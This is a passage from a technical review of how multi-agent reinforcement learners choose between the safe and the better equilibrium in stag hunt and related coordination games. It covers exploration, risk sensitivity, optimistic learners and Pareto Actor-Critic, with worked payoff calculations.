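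Two log-linear learners can also take a long time to switch equilibria. At τ = 0.1 in the game above, a pair at stag, the better equilibrium, takes about 44,000 revisions on average to move to hare, but a pair at hare takes about 970 million to move to stag. Longer training at this noise level therefore makes a pair at stag more likely to move to hare, while a pair at hare still has almost no chance of reaching stag.

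These figures apply to agents that respond immediately to what the others are doing. A Q-learner with a low learning rate averages over many rounds, so it takes a longer run of accidents to change its preferred action.

### Raising and then lowering exploration

A designer could also try a temporary burst of exploration. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied a schedule in which exploration starts low, peaks halfway through, and then falls to zero. Their agents follow a small-step equation for Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration, like the one described earlier. The stag hunt has h = 3, g = 0, c = 2 and m = 1.5, so p* is 0.6.

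A pair that starts close to stag ends up at hare and stays there after exploration stops. This depends on where the learners can come to rest at a given temperature. If an agent's partner hunts stag with a probability below 0.6, hare has the higher expected reward, so the Boltzmann rule makes the agent hunt stag less than half the time. At any resting point, therefore, either both agents hunt stag with a probability above 0.6, or both do so with a probability below 0.5.

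As the temperature rises, the resting point near stag moves down towards 0.6. If both agents have the same temperature, this resting point disappears at a τ of about 0.36, when each agent hunts stag 82% of the time. The only resting point left has each agent hunting stag about 2% of the time, so the pair falls to it. Like Q-learners that begin with high exploration, the pair stays on the hare side as the temperature comes back down.

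One agent can cause this switch alone. If it explores enough, it hunts stag about half the time, which is below the other agent's threshold of 0.6. The other agent switches to hare and is still hunting hare when the first agent stops exploring. Leonardos and Piliouras find that if either agent explores enough, the pair ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium, regardless of where the pair starts or what schedule the other agent follows.

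The same burst of exploration can move a pair from the worse equilibrium to the better one when the better one is also risk-dominant. In another of the paper's games, the players get 1 each at one equilibrium, 1.5 and 1.8 at the other, and nothing if they mismatch. The thresholds for the better action are 0.4 and 0.36, so exploration moves the pair to the better equilibrium. The paper proves that, for any number M, exploration multiplies the agents' long-run rewards by at least M in some games and divides them by at least M in others.

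These agents respond to exact expected rewards, so they can switch without a run of accidents or a long wait. In practice, a large burst of exploration may therefore endanger a stag-hunting pair more than rare mistakes do.

### Other kinds of mistakes and imitation

The mistake count assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever the population is doing. Bergin and Lipman showed in 1996 that without this assumption, either equilibrium can be the stable one, depending on how the mistake rate varies with the state of the population.

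For example, suppose the ten agents at p* = 2/3 make mistakes 10% of the time when hare is the better choice, but only 1% of the time when stag is. Leaving hare still takes seven mistakes and leaving stag still takes four, but seven mistakes at the higher rate are now more likely than four at the lower one. In the long run, all-stag is about 18 times as common as all-hare. Agents might behave like this if they experimented more when their rewards were low. To use this effect, a designer would have to make the difference in rates large enough, and how large depends on p*.

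In a model Robson and Vega-Redondo also published in 1996, agents meet in random pairs and copy the action that earned the highest average reward, instead of working out a best reply. In the running example at g = −1, p* is again 2/3. If ten agents are hunting hare and two of them switch to stag by mistake and happen to meet each other, those two earn 2 each while everyone else earns 1. The other eight then copy them, so two mistakes and a lucky match are enough to move the whole group to stag.

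Leaving stag takes three mistakes. With two hare hunters, each paired with a stag hunter, the eight stag hunters still average 1.25, more than the hare hunters' 1. With three hare hunters, the stag hunters' average can fall to 0.71. In a larger population, about a quarter of the agents must make mistakes for the population to leave stag, but two mistakes are still enough to leave hare, so rare mistakes favour stag. Imitation works here because everyone else can see what a successful pair of stag hunters earns. An independent learner can't, because it sees only its own rewards.

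### Learning quickly what the risky action is worth

Agents may also be unsure of the payoffs. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) models a very large population in which the payoff of the risky action is θ, which is unknown, plus the share of agents who took that action in the previous period. The safe action has a fixed payoff of m. In stag hunt notation, g = θ, h = θ + 1 and c = m, so p* is m − θ. Each agent receives private information about θ over time.

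The outcome depends on how fast agents learn. Koh and colleagues measure this by the precision of an agent's belief, which is one divided by its variance. If precision grows more slowly than the square of time, the population ends at the risk-dominant action, however many agents took the risky action at the start. This includes the ordinary case where agents receive one equally informative signal per period, since precision then grows in proportion to time. If precision grows faster than the square of time, the starting point can still matter in the long run. Precision can grow this fast if agents meet at random every period and learn everything their partner knows.

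When learning is slow, some agents remain pessimistic about θ for a long time. They choose the safe action, which lowers the reward for the risky action in the next period and leads slightly less pessimistic agents to choose the safe action too. When learning is fast, the pessimism can disappear before it spreads far. Fast learning can therefore preserve stag hunting at a p* above 1/2, but only if enough agents hunt stag to begin with. It can also preserve hare hunting if agents start there.

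These agents use Bayes' rule and reason about what others have concluded, which independent learners don't do, so "fast" here doesn't mean a high learning rate. One of the paper's predictions is still relevant to long training runs. If signals are precise and learning is slow, nearly everyone may take the risky action for a long time and then suddenly switch to the safe one, so a long period of successful coordination is weak evidence that it will last.

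### Learners with aspirations

Aspiration-based learning lets agents respond to whether a reward is satisfactory, using only their own rewards. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, gives each agent a set of action probabilities and an aspiration level, which is a slow running average of its rewards. An agent usually picks an action according to its probabilities and occasionally picks one at random. It then raises the probability of the chosen action:

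new probability = old probability + step size × (1 − old probability) × φ.

If the reward is at least as high as the aspiration level, φ equals the reward. If the reward falls short, φ is the reward minus ζ times the shortfall, but never less than a small positive minimum.

In the game with h = 4, c = m = 3, g = 1 and ζ = 1, two agents that have long hunted stag have aspirations near 4. If both try hare, each gets 3, which is about 1 below its aspiration, so φ is 2 rather than 3 and hare gains probability more slowly. Two agents that have long hunted hare have aspirations near 3. If both try stag, each gets 4 and φ is the full 4. The rule therefore slows a joint move to hare but not a joint move to stag. It also slows the move to stag when an agent tries it alone, because the agent's reward of 1 is well below its aspiration.

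The convergence theorem covers weakly acyclic games, including stag hunts. In these games, players can always reach a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, through a series of moves that each benefit the player who switches. If rewards are positive and the step size and the noise in rewards are small enough, the stochastically stable states are the pure equilibria. In a stag hunt, this rules out lasting mismatches, but players can still settle on hare. Convergence to the better equilibrium needs further conditions, which Chasparis derives separately.

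Chasparis (2025) notes in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* that the guarantee for the earlier version of the algorithm, without aspirations, also doesn't cover how often each equilibrium appears in coordination games. Another scheme does reach the efficient equilibrium, but its agents have to explore at agreed times, which requires communication.

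### Risk-seeking populations

Agents can also be made to like risk. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang replace an action's expected reward with its entropic value,

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the uncertain reward and E is the average over possible partners. At β = 0 this is the ordinary expected reward. A positive β gives more weight to high rewards and makes the agent risk-seeking, while a negative β makes it risk-averse. The belief threshold becomes

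p*(β) = (e^(βm) − e^(βg)) / (e^(βh) − e^(βc) + e^(βm) − e^(βg)).

In a stag hunt, this falls from 1 towards 0 as β rises, so it equals 1/2 at exactly one value of β. Above that value, all-stag is the only stochastically stable state in a large enough population, and below it all-hare is. Mohammadi and colleagues prove the same pattern for agents that choose by the Boltzmann rule, although the critical value of β may differ.

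For the running example, the critical β in the first model is 0.48 at g = −1 and 0.68 at g = −4, and it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however low g is. A more general theorem gives the same limit. With any finite number of actions, if one equilibrium's payoff exceeds the highest payoff from any other action by a margin δ, a β above (log 2)/δ is enough to select that equilibrium.

That limit also shows the method's drawback, because an agent with a β above 0.69 prefers an equal chance of gaining 2 or losing any amount to a certain reward of 1. At g = −100, it would hunt stag even if its partner had a 50% chance of staying away. This is harmless once everyone hunts stag, but the agent can lose heavily while the population is still changing or if some partners never learn.

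The paper computes the exact long-run distribution for 20 agents in a game with four actions. The best equilibrium has a payoff of 10, but an agent that chooses the corresponding action alone can lose 10. As the theorem predicts, risk-seeking agents concentrate on this equilibrium and risk-averse agents on one with a payoff of 5.

A separate simulation uses two populations of 100 agents that disagree about which equilibrium is better, with 250 runs for each setting. More runs end at the first population's preferred equilibrium as its agents become more risk-seeking. But each run has only 1,500 revisions and the chance of a mistake is about 0.000045, so most runs contain no mistakes. The simulation therefore shows which equilibrium the agents reach from an even split, but doesn't test which one survives rare mistakes.

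*Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens when only some agents are risk-seeking. It uses van Damme's stag hunt (h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 2), where p* is 2/3. In one example, 30 of 100 agents are risk-seeking, with a threshold of 0.02, and the other 70 are risk-averse, with a threshold of 0.88. In the only stochastically stable outcome, the risk-seeking agents hunt stag and the risk-averse agents hunt hare. The average reward is 1.97, slightly less than the 2 each agent would get if all hunted hare and less than half of the 4 each would get if all hunted stag.

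A designer who starts with 100 risk-neutral agents has to make at least 34 of them strongly risk-seeking for all-stag to become the stable outcome. Changing fewer can make the split stable instead, and making those few even more risk-seeking doesn't help. The designer could instead add risk-seeking agents to the original 100, but would need at least 51. In a large population, the share to change has to exceed 2p* − 1, provided those agents are risk-seeking enough. This share is a third here, but two thirds at p* = 5/6 and 98% at p* = 0.99.

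The paper does not guarantee how quickly the improvement happens, and its mistake counts suggest a very long wait. If the designer changes exactly 34 agents and the population starts at hare, three mistakes are enough to reach the split. Moving from the split to all-stag takes another 33 mistakes and falling back takes 34, so all-stag is stable by a margin of one mistake. In practice, a population that starts at hare would remain in the split, where the average reward is about 2.01.

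## What makes the better equilibrium harder to find in larger games?

In a 2 × 2 stag hunt, two agents that act at random hunt stag together in a quarter of their rounds, so they soon learn its payoff. In a larger game, they may never learn what the better equilibrium yields. Larger games can also have heavier penalties for near misses, require more agents to agree, and make value estimates more likely to be outdated or badly fitted. Some of these difficulties prevent learners from coordinating even when p* is low.

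### Finding the stag together

Suppose catching the stag takes k steps, and only one of each agent's five possible moves is right at each step. An agent moving at random makes all k right moves with probability (1/5)^k, and both agents do so at the same time with probability (1/25)^k.

| Steps needed | One agent reaches a hare | Both agents reach the stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| 3 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 15,625 |
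| 5 | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 9.8 million |

In real grids, agents are more likely to reach a given cell by chance because many routes lead to it. But if both agents need luck, the chance that both succeed is still roughly the square of the chance that one does. Until agents have caught a stag together, they have no evidence that h is larger than m. Peysakhovich and Lerer's fleeing stag, which agents never learned to hunt, is an extreme case.

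Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, trained independent learners on a variant of Markov Stag Hunt, Peysakhovich and Lerer's 5 × 5 grid game with plants in place of hares. Agents get 25 each for stepping on the stag together, −1 for stepping on it alone, and 2 for a plant. An agent freezes after its first reward, even if it is −1, and the episode ends when both agents have received a reward. Each agent therefore gets a single reward per episode, as in the matrix game.

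With h = 25, c = m = 2 and g = −1, p* is 3/26, or about 0.12. Against a partner that picks at random, stag earns 12 on average and hare earns 2. Stag is therefore risk-dominant by a wide margin in this game, although Yasir and colleagues call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant.

One stag hunt experiment varied whether the agents start in fixed corners or at random, whether the stag starts in the centre or at random, and whether it moves towards the nearest agent or at random. In each of the eight combinations, five pairs of agents trained with PPO for 4 million steps. When the stag moved towards the agents, pairs learned to hunt it much of the time in all four variants. When it moved at random, pairs in three of the four variants settled on hunting hare, with a combined reward that rarely exceeded 4 out of a possible 50.

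The stag's random movement seems to matter more than the number of random elements, since all three failures involve a randomly moving stag. Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity, by which they mean the amount of randomness, leads learners to choose hare. But pairs failed when only the stag's movement was random and succeeded when its starting square was random as well.

An agent standing next to the stag should step onto it only if its partner has more than a 3/26 chance (about 12%) of arriving at the same moment. A partner that is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares is there 4% of the time, so the step earns 0.04 on average, compared with 2 for a plant. Agents can probably learn to meet at a stag that moves predictably long before they learn to meet at one that wanders.

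A second experiment showed that the failing pairs could have hunted. For the first half of training, plants gave no reward and every step carried a penalty of 0.5, so agents had to learn to hunt. When the original rewards returned, the pairs kept earning far more than they could have from plants. By contrast, training for 12,000 iterations instead of 1,000, with searches over the learning settings, did not get pairs to stop settling for plants.

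The paper's most informative test is a baseline in which a single network controlled both agents and was trained to maximise their combined reward. This network failed in the same three variants. The rarity of joint catches can explain its failure, but distrust can't, because a central controller has no partner to doubt.

Yasir and colleagues also measured what trained hunters and trained hare gatherers earn against each other, over 5,000 episodes per pairing. These payoffs give a p* of 0.11 to 0.19 in the three failing variants, so agents choosing between the two trained policies would easily choose stag. But agents have only partly trained policies while they are learning, and a partly trained hunter earns far less than a trained one, so a p* measured after training doesn't predict where learning will end.

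### The climbing game

Giving both agents the same reward doesn't solve the problem either. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff for that pair of actions.

| | Column: first | Column: second | Column: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row: second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row: third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

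A prosocial weight changes nothing in this game, because each agent's reward already equals its partner's. Against a partner that picks at random, the actions have these averages:

| Action | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| First | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 | (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 |
| Second | (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67 | (−30 + 7 + 0)/3 = −7.67 |
| Third | (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 | (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 |

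Both agents therefore start by favouring the third action, as Claus and Boutilier note. When both play it, they get 5, but this isn't an equilibrium because the row player can raise the reward to 6 by switching to its second action. The column player can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stay there because either agent gets −30 if it tries its first action alone.

This failure requires all three actions. With only the first two, the first would be the better choice whenever the partner picked it with a probability above 37/78, or 47%. With only the first and third, the threshold would be 5/16, or 31%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so the first action would be the better choice against a partner that picks at random. With all three available, it is no longer the best choice against such a partner, because the second action brings the penalty and the third offers a way to avoid it.

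The outcome with a reward of 11 is a shadowed equilibrium, as defined in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012). Another outcome shadows an equilibrium if one agent's deviation from the equilibrium can give a lower reward than the worst such deviation from the other outcome. If one agent leaves the 11 outcome, the reward can fall to −30, while if one agent leaves the joint third action, the reward is 0 at worst. Shadowing needs at least a third action, because in a team game with two actions each, deviations from both equilibria lead to the same two mismatches, so neither can shadow the other.

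In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, each agent gets 10 if both play the first action or both play the third, and 2 if both play the second. Each gets a penalty k, which is zero or negative, if one plays the first and the other the third, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the first and third actions average (10 + k)/3 and the second averages 2/3, so the second looks best when k is below −8. Over 100 trials per setting, learners reached one of the two best outcomes less often as the penalty grew. The published curves are for joint action learners, but the paper reports the same general pattern for independent ones.

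The penalty game also has a problem that a stag hunt lacks. Even an agent that knows it could get 10 from either its first or its third action doesn't know which of the two its partner will pick. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem. It limits the optimistic learners covered in the next section, which judge an action by its best results.

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) ran modern methods 30 times each on the climbing game. Two methods in which a single learner chose both actions together consistently reached the payoff of 11. A third method also gave one network all the information but drew each agent's action separately, and it consistently settled on 7. Independent PPO learners also missed the 11. Drawing the actions separately was therefore enough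 to lose the best outcome, even with shared rewards and information. Bhustali and colleagues suggest this explanation cautiously, but the averages above support it, because each agent's update still averages over what the other might do.

### Maintaining engineering systems

In the same study, Bhustali and colleagues then tested a longer task in which four agents share a cost. Each agent looks after one component of a system. At every step, an agent has only an uncertain estimate of its component's damage and can do nothing, inspect the component or repair it. The system works if at least k of the four components work. They compared each method's cost with that of a near-optimal central planner.

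The paper's main result is that the average loss from decentralised control rises from 0.3% when all four components must work to 10.3% when one is enough. The table, calculated from the paper's cost figures, gives the average extra cost for the seven methods that choose each component's action separately and for the two that choose all four together.

| Components that must work | Planner's cost | Extra cost, separate choices | Extra cost, joint choices |
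|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.5 | 2.0 (0.3%) | 2.5 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 303.9 | 6.6 (2.2%) | 8.4 (2.7%) |
| 2 | 138.6 | 7.8 (5.6%) | 4.1 (3.0%) |
| 1 | 50.4 | 5.2 (10.3%) | 0.4 (0.9%) |

The percentages rise steadily partly because the cost of the whole system falls. In cost units, the loss peaks when two components must work. The joint methods do no better than the separate ones when three or four must work, so decentralisation can't be causing the loss there. It clearly adds to the cost when one or two must work. These figures use the best of ten runs for each method, so a typical run would do worse. All seven methods still beat the best maintenance rule of thumb the researchers could find, which cost 39% more than the planner when one component was enough.

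Is this a stag hunt? The paper's simplified version has two broken components and a large penalty for system failure. If both components must work, the agents need to repair together, and a lone repair is wasted. With equal repair costs, the belief threshold is

p* = repair cost / failure penalty.

The main experiments set the failure penalty at three times the total cost of repairing every component. With two equally expensive components, p* is therefore 1/6, so good results in this version are weak evidence that learners can overcome risk.

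If one working component is enough, exactly one agent should repair, and the agents have to settle which. The difficulty is then closer to Pareto selection than to fear of acting alone. The paper lists shadowed equilibria among the possible causes of the losses, but doesn't test them separately in the maintenance task. No single item in its breakdown of the extra costs (repairs, inspections, call-outs and failures) explained the gap across methods.

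### More agents

Now suppose that n agents hunt and that all of them must choose stag. A stag hunter gets h if every partner joins and g if even one stays away, while hare pays m in any case. Stag is then the better choice if the probability that all n − 1 partners join is above p*. If each partner independently chooses stag with probability q, the condition is

q^(n − 1) > p*,

and therefore

q > p*^(1/(n − 1)).

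The table gives the required confidence in each partner for the running example.

| g | p* | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 33% | 76% | 89% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 84% | 93% |
| −1 | 2/3 | 67% | 90% | 96% |
| −4 | 5/6 | 83% | 96% | 98% |

Adding agents can reverse the direction of learning. At g = 0.5, two untrained agents that each hunt stag half the time drift towards stag. With five such agents, an agent's four partners all hunt stag in only one round in 16, far below the threshold of 1/3, so the group drifts towards hare.

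Exploration also disrupts coordination more in a larger group. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.1 this is 19% for two agents, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Half of the random moves in a stag hunt are stag, so each partner in a group that prefers stag hunts it in 95% of rounds, but nine partners all do so in only 63% of rounds. At g = −1 this is below the threshold of 2/3, so ten agents that have learned to hunt stag will unlearn it. Two agents at the same g can keep hunting stag at any ε below 2/3.

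The formula applies when partners choose independently. If they all respond to the same signal, they tend to join or stay away together, and the required confidence is lower. If they always act alike, the required confidence is p* again, regardless of the number of partners.

### When only some agents should act

In other team tasks, the agents must not all do the same thing. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) tests a task with six agents, each of which sees a private random number between 0 and 1. The team gets +1 if only the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise.

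Agents that see only their own numbers can't do this reliably. If each acts when its number is in the top third of the range, exactly two act with probability

15 × (1/3)² × (2/3)⁴ = 0.329,

and no other shared cutoff does better. Existing methods succeeded in 23% to 45% of rounds. Gupta's method succeeded in 95.7%. It builds a graph with a node for every action available to every agent, passes information between the nodes, and gives each agent a summary before anyone acts.

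A second version adds a penalty of 0.5 when two agents whose numbers differ by less than 0.1 both act. The two highest of six random numbers are that close in 47% of rounds, so even the right choice often incurs the penalty. It is still the right choice because 0.5 is better than −1. The existing methods' success rate fell substantially, to 10–25% according to the paper's summary, while the new method's stayed at about 96%.

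Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to relative overgeneralisation. Part of the fall is a sensible response to the new rewards, since agents that can't coordinate should act less often when acting together may be penalised. But if every close pair adds a penalty, agents using the best shared cutoff still succeed in about 30% of rounds, so the rest of the fall looks like a failure of learning.

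The improvement depends on agents sharing information. When the researchers removed the links between different agents' actions, the success rate fell to the level of the independent methods. Communication alone isn't enough, since the best of the older methods also passes messages before acting and reached only 45%. Those messages are also the most likely reason it exceeded 32.9%, although Gupta and colleagues point to chance and training effects instead.

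These tests have little bearing on the stag hunt itself. Independent agents can carry out its best joint policy perfectly, because each only has to hunt stag every time, but they have trouble learning to do so.

### Moving targets

An independent learner's data become outdated as its partner learns. For example, suppose an agent at g = −1 estimates the value of stag from its last 1,000 rounds of hunting it, and its partner hunted stag in 20% of the first 900 rounds and 90% of the last 100. The partner's average is 27%, so the agent values stag at −0.19 and prefers hare, which pays 1, even though stag is worth 1.7 against the partner's current behaviour.

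Old data tend to favour hare when p* is above 1/2 because the oldest rounds come from nearly random play. They can also mislead in the other direction, if a partner used to hunt stag and has stopped. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds that a value network that takes every agent's action as input during training solves only part of the problem. The network no longer has to average over unobserved actions, but the partner's policy keeps changing and the stored experience still comes from policies the agents no longer use.

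Rewards can also vary by chance, and Matignon and colleagues stress that an independent learner can't tell why a reward was low. Its partner may have changed policy or been exploring, or the reward may have been low by chance. If the learner mistakes exploration for a policy change and adapts to it, its own change can mislead the partner in turn.

Even if the other agents' policies stay fixed while each agent learns, the group may not reach the best equilibrium. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) presents a method in which agents learn near-best replies to one another but sometimes keep their old policies when they could improve. The paper proves that play converges to an equilibrium in a broad class of games, including all team problems with finitely many states and actions, but notes that equilibria in team problems are not always optimal.

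In a 2 × 2 stag hunt, the idealised process behind their method reaches stag in half of all runs and hare in the other half, at any p*. If the two agents start with randomly chosen fixed actions, they match on stag a quarter of the time and on hare a quarter of the time. From a mismatch, whichever agent switches alone decides the outcome, and two agents with equal inertia are equally likely to do so. By comparison, policy gradient reaches stag in only 5.6% of runs at g = −4.

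It is less certain how much outdated experience contributes to failures in practice. In the maintenance study, the results of an independent method that learned from stored experience varied widely between runs, and the method rarely found the best policy in systems with spare components. Bhustali and colleagues think old, poor experience was the likely reason, but they did not test this by changing only how the method stored its data.

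### What a network can represent

Some networks can't represent the value of coordination, however much data they receive. The simplest team-value networks assign a number to each agent's action and add these numbers. If such a network is fitted to the climbing game with equal weight on all nine outcomes, it ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff against a random partner, as other learners do early in training, and it estimates the outcome worth 11 at −9.2.

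Bhustali and colleagues observed almost exactly this error. In its best run, an additive network estimated the outcome worth 11 at −8.95 and the outcome worth 6, which the agents chose, at 5.99. A more flexible network, whose output can be any function of the agents' values that never falls when one of them rises, found the outcome worth 11 only in a few exceptional runs. Bhustali and colleagues also prove that both designs fail in the simplified repair game when one working component is enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives another team game that the more flexible design can't represent, even though each agent has only two actions.

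Another conjecture is that networks learn simple policies first, and the safe policy is usually simpler. To walk to a plant, an agent only has to track itself and the plant, but to hunt, it also has to track the stag and its partner. A bias toward simple policies could have contributed to the failures in the grid world, including the central controller's, but the rarity of joint catches explains them equally well. Yasir and colleagues did not vary the network's design. Gupta and colleagues did, but in a task where agents needed each other's information to succeed, so their results don't show whether a network that could represent both policies would learn the safe one first.

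## Which other changes to the learners help, and at what cost?

A prosocial agent has to know its partner's reward. Most other remedies leave the agent selfish and change how it treats bad results, what it assumes about its partner, which rewards it trains on, or what it sees of its future partners. Several of them work by lowering the agent's belief threshold, as a prosocial weight does. Their shared drawback is that the agent also hunts stag when its partner doesn't.

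### Giving less weight to bad results

Early in training, a low reward for stag mostly reflects a partner that hasn't learned yet. Optimistic learners therefore give low rewards less weight than high ones, or none at all.

Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, ignores them completely. In a game with a single state, an action's value is the highest reward it has ever brought:

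new estimate = max(old estimate, reward).

In the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1), one joint catch raises the value of stag to 2, and lone hunts never lower it. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that agents with this rule find the best joint policy in team problems without chance events. In games like the penalty game, where two different actions can each bring 10, agents need a second rule, which is to change their preferred action only when they discover a strictly higher value. The first joint success then settles the choice for both agents.

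Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps some of the bad news. It uses one learning rate, λ₊, for rewards above the current estimate and a smaller one, λ₋, for rewards below it:

- new estimate = old estimate + λ₊ × (reward − old estimate), if the reward is at least as high as the old estimate
- new estimate = old estimate + λ₋ × (reward − old estimate), if it is lower

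For example, suppose an agent values stag at 1, with g = −4, λ₊ = 0.1 and λ₋ = 0.01. If its partner also hunts stag, the estimate rises to 1 + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 1.1, as it would for an ordinary Q-learner. If its partner doesn't, the estimate falls to 1 + 0.01 × (−4 − 1) = 0.95, whereas an ordinary Q-learner's would fall to 0.5.

Over many rounds, the estimate settles where the rises and falls balance. Let ρ be λ₋/λ₊. If c = m and the learning rates are small, the agent ends up preferring stag when its partner hunts stag with a probability above

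ρ(m − g) / (h − c + ρ(m − g)).

This threshold equals p* at ρ = 1. With g = −4, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.1 reduces it from 5/6 to 1/3. Two untrained agents drift towards stag only if the threshold is below 1/2, which requires ρ to be below (h − c)/(m − g). That limit is 1/2 at g = −1, 1/5 at g = −4 and about 1/100 at g = −100, so a designer has to know roughly how bad a lone hunt is to choose ρ.

Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. A lenient agent ignores a low reward with some probability, which starts high and falls as the agent gains experience with the action. Ignoring 90% of low rewards has the same average effect as ρ = 0.1. By the time the leniency fades, the partner should have learned to hunt stag, and even an ordinary learner prefers stag with a partner who hunts it. If the leniency fades before the partner has learned this, the pair goes back to hare.

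The table compares these learners at g = −4. The last column gives the average reward with a partner that hunts stag in 40% of rounds and never changes.

| Learner | Value of stag, partner picks at random | Prefers stag if the partner hunts it more than | Reward with the 40% partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −1 | 83% of the time | 1 |
| Hysteretic, ρ = 0.1 | 1.45 | 33% of the time | −1.6 |
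| Lenient, ignoring 90% | 1.45 | 33% of the time | −1.6, then 1 once leniency fades |
| Distributed | 2 | 0% of the time | −1.6 |

Chance can mislead optimistic agents in the same way. Suppose both hunters always come, but the stag escapes half the time, which gives each hunter −4. They then get the same rewards as they would with partners who pick at random. Hysteretic agents value stag at 1.45 and keep hunting it for an average reward of −1, although hare would give them 1. Optimism helps if a low reward comes from a partner who is still learning, but an independent learner can't tell whether that is the cause. Lenient agents eventually recover, because their estimates end up at the true average.

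Frequency Maximum Q-learning, which Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko proposed in 2002, tries to handle this by asking how often an action brings its best reward. The agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, but ranks each action by

average reward + w × (highest reward so far) × (share of tries that brought it),

where w is a weight that the designer sets. In the climbing game, this makes the first action look best to both agents against a random partner if w is above 6.

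In the running example, however, this remedy doesn't help untrained agents. Stag brings 2 half of the time and hare brings 1 every time, so both get a bonus of w. Subtracting 1 from every payoff leaves the game unchanged for the players, but it reduces hare's bonus to zero and stag's to w/2, so any w above 4 makes stag look better at g = −4. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. It also fails if rewards vary a little every time, because the highest reward then occurs only once and its share of tries shrinks towards zero.

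These rules were designed for learners that stored their values in small tables. In 2018, Lenient-DQN extended leniency to deep networks by attaching a decaying temperature to stored experiences. More recent work mostly builds optimism into the objective instead of the update rule.

### Assuming that the partner will cooperate

Pareto Actor-Critic (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022, *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) leaves the partner's actual behaviour out of its calculation. It was designed for no-conflict games, in which the same joint policies are best for every player. These include the stag hunt and any game with a common reward.

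An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) with the help of a network that estimates values (the critic). In this version, the critic estimates a value for each combination of actions. To update an agent's policy, the algorithm values each of its actions at

the maximum, over everything the others could do, of Q(own action, others' actions),

where an ordinary method would use the average over what the others do. The paper's example is van Damme's stag hunt, with h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 2 and a p* of 2/3. Against a random partner, stag averages 2 and hare 2.5. With the maximum, stag is worth 4 and hare 3, whatever the partner is doing. The payoff g no longer matters, so the agent learns to hunt stag however risky it is.

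Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto Actor-Critic with seven other methods on six tasks, with five runs each. The others included MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic has full information, and several methods that combine each agent's values into a team value. Only Pareto Actor-Critic reached a best outcome every time on all three matrix games from Claus and Boutilier (climbing for two and for three agents, and the penalty game with a penalty of 100). MAPPO solved the penalty game but neither climbing game, which fits Bhustali and colleagues' later results.

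The closest competitor was Friend Q-learning, which makes the same assumption about partners but has no separate policy. It solved both climbing games but failed in the penalty game, where agents sometimes aimed for different best outcomes and got −100. Christianos and colleagues credit the policy network with avoiding this. They may be right, but the update values both good actions at 10, so it gives agents no reason to choose the same one. If each pair had agreed only by chance, the probability of all five pairs agreeing would have been about 1 in 32.

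The other three tasks take place on grids. In Boulder Push, agents get 0.1 for each joint push, lose 0.1 for trying alone, and get another reward for finishing. Pareto Actor-Critic had the highest returns, but they were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept attempting joint pushes that failed. In a foraging task, two agents get 1 each for collecting food together, but if only one of them tries, both get −0.6. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and its approximate version had returns well above zero.

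The foraging penalty isn't very large. If we treat the moment when both agents stand beside the food as a single choice, an agent that holds back while its partner tries also gets −0.6. So h = 1, m = 0 and c = g = −0.6, and the belief threshold is 0.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or 27%. But an untrained agent chooses among five actions and tries to collect food only 20% of the time. This is below the threshold, so ordinary learners still learn to avoid trying.

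Another test used the 21 two-action games that Corrado and Hanna later studied. Pareto Actor-Critic and Friend Q-learning solved every game in all five runs, while independent Q-learning and an ordinary actor-critic sometimes failed in three of the games. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen of the games have only one equilibrium and all of them use the ranks 1 to 4 as payoffs. The stag hunt therefore has h = 4, c = 3, m = 2 and g = 1, which makes p* exactly 1/2.

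The assumption has three drawbacks. The first is the amount of computation it requires. With ten agents and four actions each, the critic has to compare 262,144 combinations of the others' actions for every action an agent considers. The approximate version avoids this by adding up values for pairs of agents, but can't represent a reward that requires three agents. It missed the best outcome in the three-agent climbing game and reached about 0.6 out of 1 in three-agent foraging. Christianos and colleagues also ran it on two StarCraft battles with seven and nine units, although these don't involve risky coordination.

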